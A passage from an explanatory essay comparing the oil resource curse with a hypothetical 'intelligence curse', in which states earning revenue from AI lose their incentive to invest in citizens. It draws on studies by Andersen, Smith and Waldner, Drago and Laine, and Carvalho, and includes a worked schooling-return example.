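Something else could also have pushed these countries towards democracy. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries that had a coup, war or other upheaval near the peak, and got similar results after excluding them. But the 13 do not include Albania, Hungary or Romania, which left communism for reasons that had little to do with their own oil fields. Hungary had one of the largest gains. The study also dropped one country at a time, but that would not show whether the three together affect the results.

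### Is the curse confined to the Gulf?

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the literature on the curse is less convincing than its size suggests. Some studies test whether oil makes countries less democratic, others whether it prolongs autocracy or makes any regime more stable, so their findings can't simply be combined. Smith and Waldner conclude that the political curse, if it exists, occurs overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

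Smith and Waldner suspect survivorship bias even there, because the sample contains only states that lasted. Without oil, a state as small as Qatar might have been absorbed by a larger neighbour, so there may be no similar state without oil to compare it with. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence of a curse. They even suggest that oil helped some new democracies survive in recent decades.

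Other results suggest that the curse also holds outside the Gulf. Wiens and colleagues got similar estimates when they controlled for being in the Middle East. Andersen and colleagues' result hardly changed when they excluded the nine countries with the highest or lowest average democracy scores, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman. But Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates remained in that sample, and neither check corrects for survivorship bias.

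The effect seems to vary by region. Blanco and colleagues describe an analysis by Anar Ahmadov that combined 29 earlier studies. On average, oil had a small negative effect on democracy. The negative effect was somewhat stronger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America the effect was positive. The political scientist Thad Dunning has proposed an explanation for Latin America, where wealth is very unequal. If oil pays for the state, rich families have less reason to fear that a democratic government will tax or confiscate their property, and so less reason to oppose democracy.

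Smith and Waldner also point to Mexico and Indonesia, two major oil producers that became democracies at the end of the twentieth century after long periods of authoritarian rule. Yet both are among the 36 countries with declining production. Mexico's output per person peaked in 1982, and its later gain in democracy was one of the largest in the study. Its transition could therefore show either that oil does not prevent democracy or that democracy became easier as output per person fell. The peak also coincided with an economic crisis, which may have weakened the government regardless of the fall in oil output.

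## Does the pattern carry over to states that live on AI revenue?

The pattern could carry over, though revenue may not be the main reason. AI could make people's work less valuable, and a government would then have less financial reason to invest in its people, even if it earned nothing from AI. No state lives on AI revenue yet, so the debate is about a hypothetical AI-rentier state that would get most of its revenue from AI systems or AI companies rather than from human work.

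### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with two reasons why states and companies look after people. People bring in money through taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxing its citizens' work therefore gains from good schools, fair courts and free speech.

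Suppose AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies stop hiring junior office staff, then replace more senior ones. Income moves from workers to the companies that make and use AI, so more tax revenue comes from those companies. Educating people no longer raises much revenue, so the government loses its financial reason to do it, and people without wages have less power to object. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They argue that nobody will have an incentive to fund schools, even if parents always want human teachers.

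Some writers compare AI to oil because both need huge investment, a few organisations control them, and their owners can earn money without relying on the wider population. These writers expect AI's effect to be stronger because oil states still need some workers and have a reason to diversify, since their oil may run out.

Drago and Laine's argument is close to Friedman's claim that rulers of oil states have little need for an educated public when oil prices are high, but they draw on academic work on the resource curse, such as Terry Lynn Karl's. None of their chapters mentions Thomas Friedman or petropolitics, and their argument includes no prediction about prices.

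The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes the case more briefly in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. Ng worries that AI could put more rulers, particularly in less democratic countries, in the same position as an oil-rich ruler who depends on foreign contractors and security forces rather than on the population. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies, like the carmaker Tesla, will want as many customers as possible, but Ng replies that Tesla sells few cars to people with no earning power.

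The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without the oil analogy. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest would have disrupted the industries they depended on. AI and robots could end that dependence. Carvalho, who presents this as a worst case, also describes how the state could lose its revenue altogether. A rich family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, then use the robots to grow its food and run its household. With no sales or wages, there would be little to tax.

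### When does a school pay for itself?

A simple example separates the effect of rents from the effect of falling wages. Suppose that schooling a child costs the government 10 and adds 50 to the child's future taxable wages, with both figures in today's money. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back 15, so it gains 5. In general, schooling pays for itself when

Tax rate × Gain in taxable wages > Cost of schooling

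Oil revenue does not appear in this condition, so a government with large oil revenue still gains 5 from each child it educates. But if AI cuts the wage gain to 20, the government gets back only 6 and loses 4, even if it has no AI revenue. The government breaks even at a wage gain of about 33.

Drago and Laine therefore go too far when they write that rentier states have no incentive to invest in people because they earn money from resources. Rents can still weaken the incentive indirectly. If oil money lets the government halve its tax rate to 15 percent, the return falls to 7.5, which is less than the schooling costs. A government that cannot borrow may also choose an oil well or data centre over a school if it returns more. And a ruler who is already rich may care less about the extra 5 than about the risk that educated citizens will organise. But rents can also pay for schools that a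 poor state could not otherwise afford.

AI's effect on wages is uncertain. If it makes skilled workers more productive, the gain from schooling could rise from 50 to 70, and the government would get back 21. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that models differ widely on which occupations are most vulnerable to AI. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett's estimate that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The incentive to fund schools could disappear much sooner. If AI replaced office workers before plumbers and builders, extra years of education might add little to wages while most people still had jobs.

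### The warning sign

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* that defines the term, they put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The average OECD government got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. They write that the curse is taking hold when governments' revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's than like the OECD average.

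By that measure, it had hardly begun. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago puts corporate taxes at only 6.5 percent of revenue in the United States. That figure covers all companies, so taxes on AI companies' profits made up a smaller share. To match Norway's reliance on oil, the United States would have to raise more than four times that 6.5 percent share from AI companies alone. However, the 2022 figures largely predate the AI boom, and they leave out the income taxes that AI companies' staff and investors pay. Neither essay estimates how much revenue comes from AI alone.

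The warning sign also measures dependence rather than neglect. Norway would trigger it, although Drago and Laine praise Norway for sharing its oil wealth. The sign could also fail to appear when it should. If AI reduced the value of schooling while AI companies avoided most taxes, a government could lose its incentive to educate people without earning much from AI.

### Why cheap AI is not like cheap oil

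The price of AI is a poor match for the price of oil in Friedman's law. Applied to AI, the law would predict that people become freer as AI gets cheaper. When oil is cheap, a ruler has less money and, in Friedman's account, needs citizens who can earn some. Cheaper AI may also reduce what its sellers earn on each task, but it lets more employers afford to replace their workers. Drago imagines an AI agent that does a junior analyst's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. If competition cut the price to $1,000, the seller might make less money, but the analyst would be even less likely to get the job back.

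Cheaper AI need not reduce total revenue, either. If the price halves and customers use three times as much, they spend 50 percent more. If they spend less on automated products overall, rents may move elsewhere. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rents on scarce inputs such as land and energy exactly when it lowers real spending on automated output. A government could then live on taxes from landowners and power companies while most people's work was worth little.

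Competition also makes AI companies unlike oil producers. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, but an AI company has to keep spending on better models or its rivals will overtake it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Carvalho took the possibility of cheap AI seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model in January 2025. If advanced AI is cheap, the leading developers will have much less market power, though companies that build products on their models may take some of the profits. Carvalho thinks the main danger would remain, because the owners of capital could still do without workers. In the schooling example, competition reduces the government's rents without restoring the wage gain.

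Governments would not necessarily turn back to their citizens if AI rents collapsed. Andersen and colleagues found that countries tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. But the World Peace Foundation's *Traumatic Decarbonization* (2024) found that none of the governments it studied responded by building a productive economy when they lost oil income through price crashes, depleted fields, secession or other disruptions. They looked for other rents and turned to repression, and the gains people made by demanding democracy did not last. Those governments could at least have gained by putting their people to work, but cheap AI might take away that option.

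### Who would collect the money?

Unlike an oil field, AI profits can leave the country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign company that runs a country's AI systems, charges a licence fee for them and books the profit abroad. A tax on robots falls on the machines but not on that profit. A levy on digital services works better because it collects some of the profit wherever the servers are.

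Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to be mainly in the United States and China. Most other governments would lose income tax as jobs disappeared and would struggle to replace it by taxing foreign companies. Like rentier states, they would have a weak incentive to invest in people, but they would lack a rentier state's money. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens countries that rely on outside suppliers for their AI to Middle Eastern states when American and European companies produced their oil. That comparison suits these governments better than one with modern Saudi Arabia.

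Even a government with AI companies at home might not control the money. Most oil exporters took over their oil industries in the 1970s, but private companies own the leading AI systems in the United States. Carvalho predicts that the government would have to negotiate taxes with these companies, which would give them a say in what it funds. In an autocracy, the ruler might gain more. The political scientist Kaire suggests in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that China's AI industry could create a new elite that owes its success to Xi Jinping, making him less dependent on the established one. Kaire adds that nobody knows yet how far this will go.

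### Would democracy protect people?

Wiens and colleagues found that oil seems to do little harm to established democracies, and Drago and Laine accept this. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Guyana was a democracy when it found oil and has serious political problems, but in *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll blame these on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and on politicians' weak commitment to democracy.

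AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. An oil state needs people to fight, collect taxes and run the courts, and those people can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that citizens contribute to the state through taxes, the security forces and the legal system, and that AI could replace them in all three. Its example of what happens without the tax contribution is rentier states. No oil state has lost all three contributions, so a democracy that survived an oil boom might not survive losing them to AI.

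There is some evidence that AI already helps governments control their people. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that it helped them suppress further unrest. But China was already undemocratic, and its police are still human. Drago and Laine are themselves unsure whether AI would make coups easier. Someone seizing power with an AI army would need the cooperation of fewer people, but programmers could limit what the army may do.

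Democracies also spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites a study that attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. Retired people no longer earn taxable wages, but they vote, and the spending on them weakens the claim that governments invest only where they expect a financial return. Still, current workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own, so the example cannot show what voters could win if hardly anyone worked.

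A rich democracy would also start from a better position than most oil states did. Many of the worst-governed oil states were poor before they found oil, and it is easier for a government never to build a school than to close one that parents rely on. AI might also make it so cheap to support people that even a slightly generous state could provide for them well. Drago and Laine answer that competition would make states less generous, since a state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Supporting people might also not be cheap if land and energy became more expensive.

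### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states treat their people so differently that it is unclear which of them an AI-rentier state would resemble. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

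Some writing on AI ignores this variation. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, calls Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman rentier states and says most of their citizens live in "abject poverty", but Oman's record makes it a poor example.

Eibl and Hertog argue that an oil-rich elite facing no threat will tend to keep the money, but a credible danger of revolt can push it to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this danger would protect people under an autocracy with advanced AI. The ruler would still have no financial reason to invest in people and could go back to repression at any time. Surveillance could expose nearly every plot, and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. These are predictions about technology, so Oman's history can't confirm or refute them.

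### Norway and the proposed remedies

Norway is the most hopeful precedent. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The best outcome Drago and Laine see for a world without human work is a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can rise by their own efforts. They doubt many countries could copy Norway, because few have institutions as strong as it had before it found oil.

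They propose building defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. They would also spread AI widely and favour tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. Finally, they would strengthen democratic institutions and prepare ways to share AI wealth, such as a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies. Ng also wants wider access, through cheaper tools and training. Carvalho proposes strengthening competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and having countries outside the United States own AI systems themselves.

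Only tools and training that keep people productive would preserve the wage gain in the schooling example, and Drago and Laine admit that these will not work forever. Competition policy would limit the power of AI companies but would not make anyone more employable. *Position* proposes that governments start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. The tax would pay for support, but the more it raised, the more the state would depend on AI for its revenue. Citizens would then need enough political power to decide how the government spent the money.
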